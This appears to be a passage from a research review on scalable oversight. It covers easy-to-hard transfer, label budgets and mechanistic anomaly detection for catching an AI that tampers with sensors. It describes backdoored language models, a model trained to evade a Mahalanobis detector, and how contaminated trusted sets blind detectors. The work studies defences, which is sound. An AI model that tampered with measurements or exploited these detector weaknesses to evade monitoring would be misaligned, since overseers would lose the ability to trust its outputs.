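| Definition | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| School grade or expert rating | People assign it | Reflects how people learn |
| Length of the answer, or number of steps | Count | Its meaning changes between subjects |
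| Error rate across many models | Run the models and mark the answers | Requires known answers and changes as models improve |

These definitions often differ on which questions are hard. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in arithmetic word problems but at −0.08 in competition mathematics. Answer length correlated with difficulty at 0.56 in competition mathematics but at −0.28 in professional knowledge, where models tended to find questions with longer answers easier. The competition set contained only problems from the highest official level, which may have weakened some of its correlations. School grade predicted difficulty poorly in almost every case.

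One third-grade question asks what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. It fell in the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. Both models correctly answered a college question from the easiest bin, about an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another. A person needs years of study to answer the enzyme question, but a model has probably read many textbooks that name this class of enzyme, so it may need little more than recall. A wrong answer key could also make an easy question look hard, but Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest bins and found few such errors.

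The mismatch is partly good news for the overseer. People can label only questions that are easy enough for them, but how far the training carries may depend on which questions are hard for the model. If the two kinds of difficulty are only loosely related, a set of questions that are easy for people can still include many that are hard for the model, giving it better coverage than its grade level suggests. This may partly explain the strong transfer that Hase and colleagues found. But Kordi and colleagues could calculate these correlations only for questions that people had already answered, and the relation may differ for questions beyond human ability.

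### Training with rewards

Poor transfer from easy tasks to hard ones may come partly from fine-tuning on written solutions. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training Qwen models on simpler tasks improved their performance on more complex ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning worked best. Transfer largely disappeared when the researchers kept the procedure the same but changed how they represented the task, so a trusted set can lack coverage in representation as well as difficulty.

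Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, rewarded models for correct answers to competition problems from a single level of difficulty. A language model had assigned the levels from a written description of the reasoning each required. Their results for the hardest level allow a rough calculation of the recovered share. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 22.5% on those problems without further training and 47.5% after training on the same level. Training on the easiest level gave 32.5%, and training on the middle level gave 45%:

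(32.5 − 22.5) / (47.5 − 22.5) = 40%

(45 − 22.5) / (47.5 − 22.5) = 90%

Here too, the benefit shrinks as the gap widens. These figures are uncertain because the scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only 40 test problems per level. Chen and colleagues also used the test set to choose which version of each model to keep. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on hard problems added just 2.5 points on the hardest level, too small a gain to calculate a meaningful share from. Models trained on hard problems kept their accuracy on easy ones, unlike some of those in Kordi and colleagues' experiment.

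Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, generated puzzles with a known logical structure to avoid the risk that models had already seen the questions. One type was a word problem that required a chain of arithmetic steps. Models were trained on problems with one to five steps and tested on problems with six to eighteen. After reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 16% to 87% on six-step problems, but only from 3% to 27% on problems with eleven or more steps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 44% to 87% on these longer problems. Ordering the training problems from easy to hard gave no consistent advantage over a random order. Fine-tuning on written solutions sometimes made models worse at long problems.

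This experiment mainly tests capability. Mordig and colleagues wanted to know whether practice on short chains teaches a model the rules for building longer ones, and they didn't first establish that the models could solve the long problems. Some of the improvement may still be elicitation, since reinforcement learning generally helped where a model already had some ability, and the smaller Llama model could solve 95% of one-step problems before training. Without a comparison with models trained on long chains, the results can't separate elicitation from new capability. A failure at eighteen steps is weak evidence against ELK methods because the model may have had no answer to report.

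When people can label questions at several levels of difficulty, training on a mixture seems safer than training on only the easiest or hardest. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a form of distillation in which a student model learns from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own attempts. Students trained only on very easy or very hard mathematics generally did worse than those trained on a varied set.

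### Spending a label budget

Hard labels cost more and contain more mistakes, so an overseer who could buy some might still do better with easy ones. Suppose an easy label costs $1 and is wrong 5% of the time, while a hard label costs $4 and is wrong 20% of the time. The labels are yes or no, and the errors are random. Each wrong label then cancels a right one, and *n* labels with error rate *e* are worth roughly

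*m* = *n*(1 − 2*e*)²

perfect labels. Suppose also that unlimited perfect hard labels would add 30 points to accuracy on hard questions, that *m* perfect ones add 30 × *m*/(*m* + 40), and that easy labels deliver 75% of what the same number of equally accurate hard labels would.

With $400, the overseer can buy 400 easy labels, worth 324 perfect ones, or 100 hard labels, worth 36:

gain from easy labels = 0.75 × 30 × 324/364 ≈ 20.0 points

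gain from hard labels = 30 × 36/76 ≈ 14.2 points

| Budget | Easy labels | Gain | Hard labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 400 | 20.0 | 100 | 14.2 |
| $1,136 | 1,136 | 21.6 | 284 | 21.6 |
| $4,000 | 4,000 | 22.2 | 1,000 | 27.0 |

Easy labels add more points than hard labels when the budget is small, because the overseer can buy enough of them to get most of their benefit. But easy labels can never add more than 22.5 points, and hard labels add more once the budget exceeds about $1,136. The result also depends on how well easy labels transfer. With a $400 budget and a share of 57%, as in the third-grade example, easy labels still add 15.2 points, compared with 14.2 for hard labels. With a share of 40%, they add only 10.7 points, fewer than hard labels do.

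Hase and colleagues ran experiments comparing probes trained on easy labels with probes trained on hard ones. When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, the probes trained on easy labels did better on hard questions more often than not, with at most 320 labels of either kind. When hard labels were twice as likely to be wrong as easy ones, easy labels were the better choice once at least 10% of them were wrong.

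*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* found a similar dependence on budget, although it varied the accuracy of the labels and kept the difficulty of the questions the same. Accurate labels cost $1 each and unreliable ones $0.10. With budgets of up to $64, it was best to buy only unreliable labels. Between $256 and $512 a mixture worked best, and from $1,024 it was best to buy only accurate ones. These prices are hypothetical, and real expert labels can cost far more. Larger models needed fewer accurate labels, as one would expect if the labels were eliciting knowledge.

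The formula above assumes that errors are random. If experts make the same mistakes, their labels would instead favour a human simulator, as in the vault example. Learning from an error-prone supervisor raises other problems too, but this one alone is some reason to prefer labels on easy questions, even when the overseer can get labels on hard ones.

### Why the hard questions must have known answers

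Researchers have to grade the answers to the hard questions to measure transfer, so every "hard" question in these experiments is one that somebody has solved or that a computer generated along with its answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort produces a reliable label.

This also limits what the experiments can show about ELK. An honest reporter and a simulator of expert opinion agree on any question that experts have answered correctly, so either would recover 100% of the gap.

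*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle in AI safety research. Developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. But they can't measure whether the training carried over if nobody can judge the new designs. They would then need either a theory that predicts generalization or a better way to judge the hard task.

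For experiments, Bowkis and colleagues propose two substitutes. The first is to have non-specialists oversee a task that only specialists can judge. A model that had learned to predict the non-specialists' opinions would be detectable because it would repeat their mistakes. The second is to ask a research question that scientists settled after the model's training data ends. If most experts had expected the wrong result, the model's answer would show whether it was repeating expert opinion or had worked out the truth.

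## Can a description of normal behaviour, fitted to trusted examples, flag tampering?

Probes and fine-tuned models learn to apply a label, such as "true" or "safe", from trusted examples, and then apply it to cases that nobody can check. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't use such labels. The overseer builds a description of how a model normally produces its outputs on trusted examples, then distrusts any output the model produces in another way.

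### The usual reason for a safe-looking diamond

ARC's 2022 proposal starts from the regularities in footage of a safe diamond. Millions of pixels form a very particular arrangement, cameras at different angles show the same scene, and the diamond stays in place from frame to frame. A predictor that reproduces these regularities on tampering-free data must contain some mechanism that generates them. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation may be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC wants to find this explanation in the predictor's weights, then check whether it still accounts for each new prediction of a safe-looking diamond.

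Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Normally, it stays the same because small disturbances don't rearrange the diamond's atoms. ARC argues that this explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom, because the swap would still be an enormous disturbance that the robber engineered to leave the same arrangement behind.

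A real predictor would probably predict a safe-looking diamond for several reasons. Tampering could be one of them even if it never happens in the trusted data, because the predictor may assign it some probability. Suppose that, among the predicted cases where the diamond looks safe, 90% are explained by no one attempting a theft, 9.9% by a guard stopping the thief, and 0.1% by tampering. The overseer can't tell which reasons are bad but is confident that the bad ones account for less than 0.5% of these cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 99.5% could then be the full set of good ones.

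The first two reasons together cover 99.9%, so they qualify as a set that doesn't include tampering. ARC would therefore flag a new case that depends on tampering. A case that depends on the guard passes, because the other two reasons cover only 90.1% without him, so every set that qualifies includes him.

Nobody can yet carry out this calculation on a large model. ARC said in 2022 that it lacked an adequate definition of an explanation. Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted formal definition either. Experimenters therefore use statistical stand-ins for the reason behind an output.

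### Compared with a truth classifier

A classifier that tracks the outcome and one that reads the measurements fit a clean trusted set equally well, and training produces one or the other. Anomaly detection does not require choosing between them. It needs no examples of tampering, and the developers don't have to work out which part of the model's computation represents the diamond. They supply the model and some inputs on which they assume its behaviour is normal. They may also supply untrusted inputs, but without labels for the anomalies. Jenner points out that with such labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning.

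An alarm gives the overseer a reason to discard or investigate the output, but it doesn't reveal where the diamond is, whereas a truthful answer would. An anomaly detector also can't expose a model that always answers by simulating a human, because the model produces its trusted answers that way too. And it should flag a correct answer if the model reached it in an unusual way, as when Bob's faulty rules in the quirky models sometimes give the right answer.

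ARC also distinguishes its proposal, which looks for unusual processing, from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A model may process a strange input normally or an innocent-looking one abnormally. In one of ARC's toy examples, a program draws shapes from a string of bits, and a detector then looks for squares in the centre of the image. The detector usually fires because the program drew a square there, but occasionally because four unrelated lines happened to form one. ARC wants a method that can distinguish these cases using the activations of the program and the detector together.

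### A mean, a covariance and a distance

The simplest implementation treats the activations on trusted examples as a cloud of points and measures how far a new point lies from it. The developers calculate the mean μ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation vector *z* is

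distance(*z*) = √[(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)]

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives a deviation of a given size more weight in directions where trusted examples vary less.

Suppose one activation is high when the cameras will show a diamond, and another is high when the diamond is in the vault. The trusted examples include both safe diamonds and open thefts, so the two activations rise and fall together. Let both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.8. The formula becomes

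distance = √[(*z*₁² − 1.6*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / 0.36]

A clear success at (2, 2) and a fake positive at (1, −1) then have these distances:

success: √[(4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36] = √4.44 ≈ 2.1

fake: √[(1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36] = √10 ≈ 3.2

The fake is nearer to the mean in straight-line distance, at 1.4 compared with 2.8. The Mahalanobis distance puts it further away because its two activations differ, which they rarely do on trusted examples. The calculation uses no label for either activation and no example of tampering.

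Activations also represent features of the input, such as its topic, length and wording, so a large Mahalanobis distance can mean that the input is unfamiliar even if the model processes it as usual. The distance is therefore only a rough substitute for ARC's question about reasons.

### Adding unlabelled test data

Some detectors learn only from trusted data. Researchers call this setting "online" because such a detector can judge each new case as it arrives. An "offline" detector also learns from a collection of unlabelled test examples, some of which may be anomalous. Online detection suits settings where the first bad action could be disastrous, while offline detection suits those where developers can collect mistakes and reduce them over time.

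One offline method, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. If the test examples then vary far more in one direction, a group of anomalies may be responsible, so the method gives that direction extra weight. This works best when many anomalies have the same cause. EleutherAI notes in an interim report on its experiments that Bob follows a single rule on each dataset, which probably makes the offline problem easier.

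### High scores on the original quirky models

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues tried an online detector on their quirky models. They trained a probe at every layer on easy Alice prompts and combined each example's scores from all layers into one vector. They then fitted a mean and covariance to these vectors and used the Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard prompts from Alice's.

The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. Scores were nearly perfect on most of the datasets where the models had clearly learned Bob's rule. They were lower, between 0.69 and 0.90, on the datasets of capitals, science questions and authors. Mallen and colleagues left out the population questions because the answer to every easy one was "yes".

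EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score on this task just by recognising the name. Finding "Bob" unfamiliar would be enough, even if the detector picked up nothing about how the model answered.

### Varying the names

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, open models from 2023 and 2024, to answer correctly for the first group and follow the faulty rule for the second. The data for the detectors differed in several ways at once:

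| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| Names | Four Alice-like | The other twelve Alice-like and twelve Bob-like |
| Questions | From the fine-tuning data | Held out |
| Intended behaviour | Correct answers | Correct answers or the faulty rule |

Every name in the test set is new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer identifies an anomaly. With the extra names, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral scored higher than before only on modular addition, and it often scored much lower.

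The next table compares an online detector, the local outlier factor, with the offline quantum entropy method. The local outlier factor measures how isolated a new point is compared with its nearest trusted neighbours. Each score is an AUROC for separating Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones and combines all layers.

| Dataset | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
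|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58* | 0.62* |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57* | 0.39* |
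| Inference | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

(An asterisk marks a model that failed to learn the difference between the two groups of names on that dataset.)

Arithmetic was easy for both detectors. On other tasks, the results depended heavily on the model, so an overseer who had tested a detector on one model would have learned little about how it would perform on the other. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, slightly worse than the local outlier factor. On sentiment, unlabelled test data raised the score on Mistral from 0.66 to 0.98, but anomalies were common in that data. If a deployed system rarely tampered, an offline detector would have far fewer anomalies to learn from.

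Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded the pairs marked with an asterisk, because a detector has nothing to find when a model behaves the same for every name. But their averages match the individual scores only if those pairs are included. Without them, the online average is 0.83 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama, so most of the apparent gap between the models disappears. Llama still scores poorly on population, although it had learned Bob's rule there.

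The detectors got a perfect score for Mistral on modular addition, even though the model had not learned to answer differently for the two groups. They may have picked up a distinction between the names that fine-tuning left in the activations but that had little effect on the answers. On Mistral, quantum entropy also did almost as well when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed (0.93) as when they differed (0.96). A detector of unusual reasoning should behave this way, but so would one that recognised the type of name, and these scores can't show which kind it is.

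On two datasets, the balance of correct answers almost reversed between the trusted and test sets. More than 99% of the trusted science questions had the answer "true", while more than 99% of the test questions had the answer "false". In the population dataset, where the hard questions are about smaller places, the answer was "yes" for all the easy Alice-like examples that Johnston and colleagues checked and for none of the hard ones. They hadn't intended such a large shift but kept both datasets to see how the detectors would perform.

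A detector fitted almost entirely to "true" answers may treat any "false" answer as abnormal, including an honest one. That could explain the weak science results, but Mistral's detectors did very well on population despite the same reversal. In EleutherAI's plots of a middle layer, the activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts differed along the direction of greatest variation, while those for easy and hard prompts differed along another. This may be why the detector could still rank the anomalies as more unusual than the hard but normal questions.

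Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, and that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and better tests. Combining several detectors may not help much, because methods that read activations seem mostly to succeed and fail in the same cases. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts internal features never active on trusted examples.

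### How far trusted examples account for an output

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) adapts influence functions instead of comparing activations. Influence functions are a statistical tool for estimating how a training example affects a model's behaviour on another example. The adapted version compares each new output with trusted examples, assuming that two outputs that rely on the same internal mechanisms should both get worse when those mechanisms change.

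The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by adding random changes to its weights, while a pull towards the original weights keeps the copies close to it. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new one. The new example has no trusted label, so the method uses the answer that the original model gave. The usual score is the average correlation between these losses:

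score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *t* of corr[loss(*t*), loss(*x*, model's answer)]

The correlation is taken across the altered copies, and a low score signals an anomaly. Suppose the loss on a trusted example is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in four copies. A new output with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example. A second output with losses of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0, so the trusted example does not account for it.

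Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern that makes an image classifier label everything "airplane". They theorise that a backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it depends mostly on weight changes that barely affect the loss on clean examples. In a small digit classifier, they ranked directions in weight space by their effect on that loss. The top 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient energy for clean images, but reaching 90% for images with the trigger took the top 1,605.

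On BackdoorBench, a collection of attacks on image classifiers, the best online version of the method had an average score of 0.93 across seven attacks and four image datasets. The next best defence scored 0.83. These figures are defence effectiveness ratings, which can't be compared with AUROCs:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 9 points scores (0.95 − 0.09 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, and this requires knowing which images contain the trigger. The results also come from models trained on data that was 5% poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, the margin shrank to 0.04 (0.63 against 0.59).

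Functional attribution's advantage was clearest in language models. One model insulted users whose biographies implied that they were software engineers, so its trigger had no fixed wording. On this model, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55 and functional attribution had 0.98. On another model, trained to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector when the trigger appeared, the scores were 0.66 and 1.00, but nobody had trained that model to evade functional attribution. Functional attribution is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per example on a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors.

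### Why a backdoor is an easier target than tampering

ARC recommended backdoors as a test because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms, and the experimenters know which inputs activate each one. But ARC considered this distinction much more artificial than the one between a real diamond and a doctored camera feed. An attacker trains a backdoor into a model with examples of the bad behaviour, whereas an AI might tamper the first time it sees an opportunity, without such training.

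Tampering may also use the same parts of a model as honest work. An AI that protects a diamond and one that fools the cameras both have to predict thieves, locks and light. The theory behind functional attribution assumes that the bad behaviour has little effect on normal performance, which isn't true of a general ability to plan. ARC hoped that a detector could still separate two behaviours that share parts of a model, but success on backdoors is weak evidence that it can.

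Keenan and colleagues ran one test closer to ELK, on the original quirky addition models. With only Alice's examples as the trusted set, an offline version of their method separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly. The test used the two original names and kept the difficulty the same in both sets, so it left out the new names and harder questions that had made Johnston and colleagues' task difficult.

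Another recent method replaces the mean and covariance with an entire model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. They had trained one suspect to quote Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Prompts that triggered this scored 204 standard deviations above a harmless baseline, while similar prompts without the trigger scored 3.7. For a political slant that appeared only when federal employees asked about policy, the figures were much closer, at 7.0 and 3.7. These are again behaviours that someone trained into a model, and the method needs a clean model to start from.

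### Legitimate but unfamiliar behaviour

A narrow trusted set can make honest behaviour look as suspicious as tampering. In the example with two activations, a genuine success at (4, 4) is 4.2 from normal, while the fake is only 3.2 away. ARC recognised this problem in its proposal: if the trusted data contains no attempted thefts, a clever new defence that really protects the diamond is also an unusual reason for it to appear safe. ARC suggested checking whether two sensors still agree because both detect the diamond, but set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. Mallen and colleagues warned that when a detector has seen only easy questions, it may be hard to choose a threshold that accepts truthful answers to hard ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for such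 false alarms using 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. They suggest that developers add similar harmless cases to the training data so that a detector no longer treats them as unfamiliar.

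## What happens when the trusted set is small or secretly contaminated?

Even a well-chosen trusted set may be too small to reveal rare tampering, or may contain tampering that nobody noticed. Suppose an overseer verifies *n* episodes and finds no tampering. If tampering affects a share *p* of all such episodes, the chance that *n* independent ones are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

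(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step approximates ln(1 − *p*) as −*p*, which is accurate when *p* is small. For 5,000 episodes, the number of trusted programs in the vault benchmark, the bound is 0.06%. A system that ran a million episodes of the same kind could still tamper with 600 of them. To lower the bound to one in a million, the overseer would have to verify three million episodes.

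The bound holds only for the population the episodes came from. In the vault, 10% of the untrusted programs are fake positives, more than 160 times the rate the bound allows for the easy, trusted ones.

The calculation also treats the episodes as independent, although the 5,000 programs come from only 29 easy templates. If the template alone determined whether an action could tamper with the measurements, the overseer would in effect have checked 29 cases, and up to about 10% of such templates could still allow tampering. The bound also assumes that verification catches all tampering. If it catches only a share *c*, the bound rises to 3/(*cn*). A check that detects one in seven tampered episodes would therefore allow a tampering rate of up to 0.42%.

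### Fewer examples than dimensions

Anomaly detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance need the covariance matrix of the trusted activations, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for a layer with 4,096 activations. A set of *n* examples can vary around its mean in at most *n* − 1 directions, so 500 trusted examples leave at least 3,597 directions with an estimated variance of zero. The matrix then has no inverse, and the distance is undefined because it is computed from that inverse. In effect, any deviation from the mean in one of those directions would look infinitely abnormal, even in an honest example.

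Having more examples than dimensions doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the developers have 8,192 examples, twice the number of dimensions. Random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. A deviation in the direction with the lowest estimate would look 3.4 times as large as it is.

The usual repairs simplify the matrix:

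| Repair | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Keeps only directions in which trusted examples vary, or only the main ones | Tampering that shows up in the other directions |
| Diagonal covariance | Treats the activations as unrelated | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
| Shrinkage | Mixes the matrix with a simpler one, such as a diagonal matrix | Some of the contrast between directions |

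Keenan and colleagues used 5% shrinkage for the Mahalanobis detectors they compared with their own method. Johnston and colleagues tried versions of the other two repairs. The choice of repair can change which example looks more anomalous. In the earlier example of two activations with a covariance of 0.8, the fake was at distance 3.2 and the genuine success at 2.1. Shrinking the covariance by 5%, to 0.76, would keep that order, with the fake at 2.9 and the success at 2.1. A diagonal covariance would reverse it, putting the fake at 1.4 and the success at 2.8.

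Other detectors can work with fewer trusted examples. When Keenan and colleagues varied the trusted set from 50 to 2,500 images for one backdoored classifier, adding images beyond 250 helped little. With 50 images, one version of the method still had an AUROC of 0.988. But the method also used a separate set of 2,500 clean images to make the altered copies of the model, so it needed far more than 50 clean images in total.

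*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for poisoned images in a classifier's training data. It reconstructs each image's activations as a weighted mixture of trusted examples from the same class, then looks for a deviation that many images in the class share. With very few trusted examples, the mixture can't reproduce the normal variation within the class, and the method can't set a reliable threshold. The detection rate mostly levelled off at around 30 trusted examples per class, or 300 images for a dataset with ten classes and 3,000 for one with a hundred.

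One problem with a small trusted set is that a poisoned image has to stand out more to be flagged. To limit false alarms to a nominal 1%, their formula places the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the trusted average when there are 30 examples, and 8.0 when there are three.

### Choosing from a short list

A small trusted set can be more useful when a large untrusted set has already narrowed the possible answers. Suppose half of the sensor readings in an untrusted set are genuine and average 0, while the other half are false and average 50. The untrusted set alone doesn't show which half is genuine, but it narrows the genuine average to 0 or 50. One verified reading of 1 is then enough to identify it as 0.

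*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes semi-verified learning, in which a learner has a few verified points from the distribution of interest and *n* untrusted points in *d* dimensions. A fraction α of the untrusted points also come from that distribution, but the learner doesn't know which ones. An adversary may choose the rest after seeing the genuine points.

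Their theorem for estimating an average assumes that the genuine data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and that *n* is at least *d*/α. With a failure probability that falls exponentially as α*n* grows, an efficient algorithm then produces a list of candidate averages with these properties:

number of candidates ≤ *C*₁/α

distance from the true average to the nearest candidate ≤ *C*₂σ√(log(2/α)/α)

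*C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. If at least 51% of the points are genuine, one candidate is enough. Otherwise, a number of verified points proportional to the logarithm of the list's length should be enough to choose from it. Neither the length of the list nor the error grows with the number of dimensions.

The result holds because false points that resemble the genuine ones shift the average only slightly, while those that differ greatly form a separate cluster, which the algorithm can list as another candidate. But even the nearest candidate may be some distance from the true average, and verified points can't improve a list of poor candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that the low accuracy of earlier lists also gave semi-verified learners large errors, and studies when more accurate lists are possible.

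Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for other learning problems, in which the learner minimises an average loss. This version requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A large neural network's loss isn't strongly convex. Their more general bound covers linear classifiers, which include most probes, but it is so loose in their own example that it is almost meaningless.

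For tampering detection, the most important assumption is that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the genuine part of the untrusted data. A trusted set of easy cases violates it. Suppose that, along one direction in a model's activations, genuine hard episodes average 4, tampered ones average −3 and easy trusted ones average 0. The untrusted data would correctly narrow the candidates for the genuine average to 4 and −3, but the trusted average is closer to −3, so the tampered episodes would be mistaken for the genuine ones.

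A trusted set can also fail to favour either candidate. For example, the 5,000 clean vault programs don't distinguish the outcome rule from the measurement rule. True labels for a small random sample of the untrusted programs that look good would quickly settle the matter, but the overseer doesn't have those labels. A fifth of these programs are fakes, so such a sample of 14 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one fake.

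### Three kinds of contamination

The effect of a mistake in the trusted set depends on whether it follows a pattern that a model can learn. Suppose something is wrong with 50 of the 5,000 trusted vault programs:

| Contamination | Errors made by the outcome rule | Errors made by the measurement rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 50 labels flipped at random | 50 | 50 |
| 50 labels that repeat a mistake people make when every measurement looks good | 50 | 0 |
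| 50 fakes that passed verification as safe | 50 | 0 |

Random flips weaken the training signal but don't favour either rule. With enough examples, the correct labels outweigh them.

The human mistakes and the undetected fakes are all programs with good measurements, no diamond and a label of "safe". They therefore favour the measurement rule, just as labelling errors favour a human simulator. The overseer assembled the trusted set to teach the model where the diamond is, but with 1% contamination, "all the measurements look good" fits the labels better. Collecting more data in the same way makes this worse, because 50,000 programs would contain 500 labels that count against the outcome rule.

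Human mistakes and undetected tampering need different remedies. If people misunderstand a situation, better instructions or a more expert judge may correct the label. If an AI has made a stolen diamond look safe on every instrument, an expert reading the same instruments will probably agree with the wrong label. An AI that searches for plans that pass verification could contaminate the data this way even if nobody intended to poison it.

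### How hidden tampering widens the normal range

An anomaly detector uses no labels, so mislabeling can't affect it, but episodes with tampering in its trusted set change what it treats as normal. Suppose one activation has mean 0 and variance 1 in clean episodes, and always equals 10 when someone tampers. A detector fitted to clean data scores tampering at 10 standard deviations from the mean.

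If a share ε of the trusted set is tampered with, the mean and variance become

mean = 10ε

variance = (1 − ε) + 100ε(1 − ε)

and the score for tampering falls to

score = (10 − 10ε) / √[(1 − ε)(1 + 100ε)] = 10√[(1 − ε) / (1 + 100ε)]

| Contamination | Mean | Standard deviation | Score for tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

A detector that raises an alarm at 3 standard deviations would catch the tampering at 2% contamination but miss it at 10%. More extreme tampering wouldn't make it detectable at 10%, because the tampered examples inflate the standard deviation the detector uses to measure them. As the distance grows, the score rises toward √[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 7 for 2% contamination and 3 for 10%.

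With a single activation, the detector would still rank tampered episodes above nearly all clean ones, so the AUROC would hardly change and a lower threshold would solve the problem. A lower threshold no longer solves it when the detector combines many activations. Suppose the detector uses 100 independent activations, each with variance 1, and tampering affects only the first. With a clean trusted set, a normal episode has a distance of about 10, give or take 0.7, and a tampered one about 14.1. With 10% contamination, the typical distance is 10.0 for a normal episode and 10.4 for a tampered one, and ordinary variation in the other 99 activations hides most of that difference.

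### Backdoor defences with a poisoned clean set

Research on backdoors provides direct tests of contamination, since many defences require a small set of clean examples. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, deliberately placed bad examples in the clean sets of five defences:

| Defence and task | Bad examples in clean set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set | No defence or guessing |
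|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Share found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD: find models with backdoors | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: learn despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

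Poisoning just one image in a hundred made the Frequency Detector much worse than guessing. MW-Net lost only about 9 points of accuracy when a fifth of its set was mislabelled, but the mislabelled examples had no trigger, so nothing linked them to a backdoor.

Both backdoor-removal methods add a trigger to some of the clean images and retrain the model to give the correct answer anyway. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the methods differ because I-BAU does this to fewer images, so a handful of images that train the model to do the opposite can more easily outweigh them.

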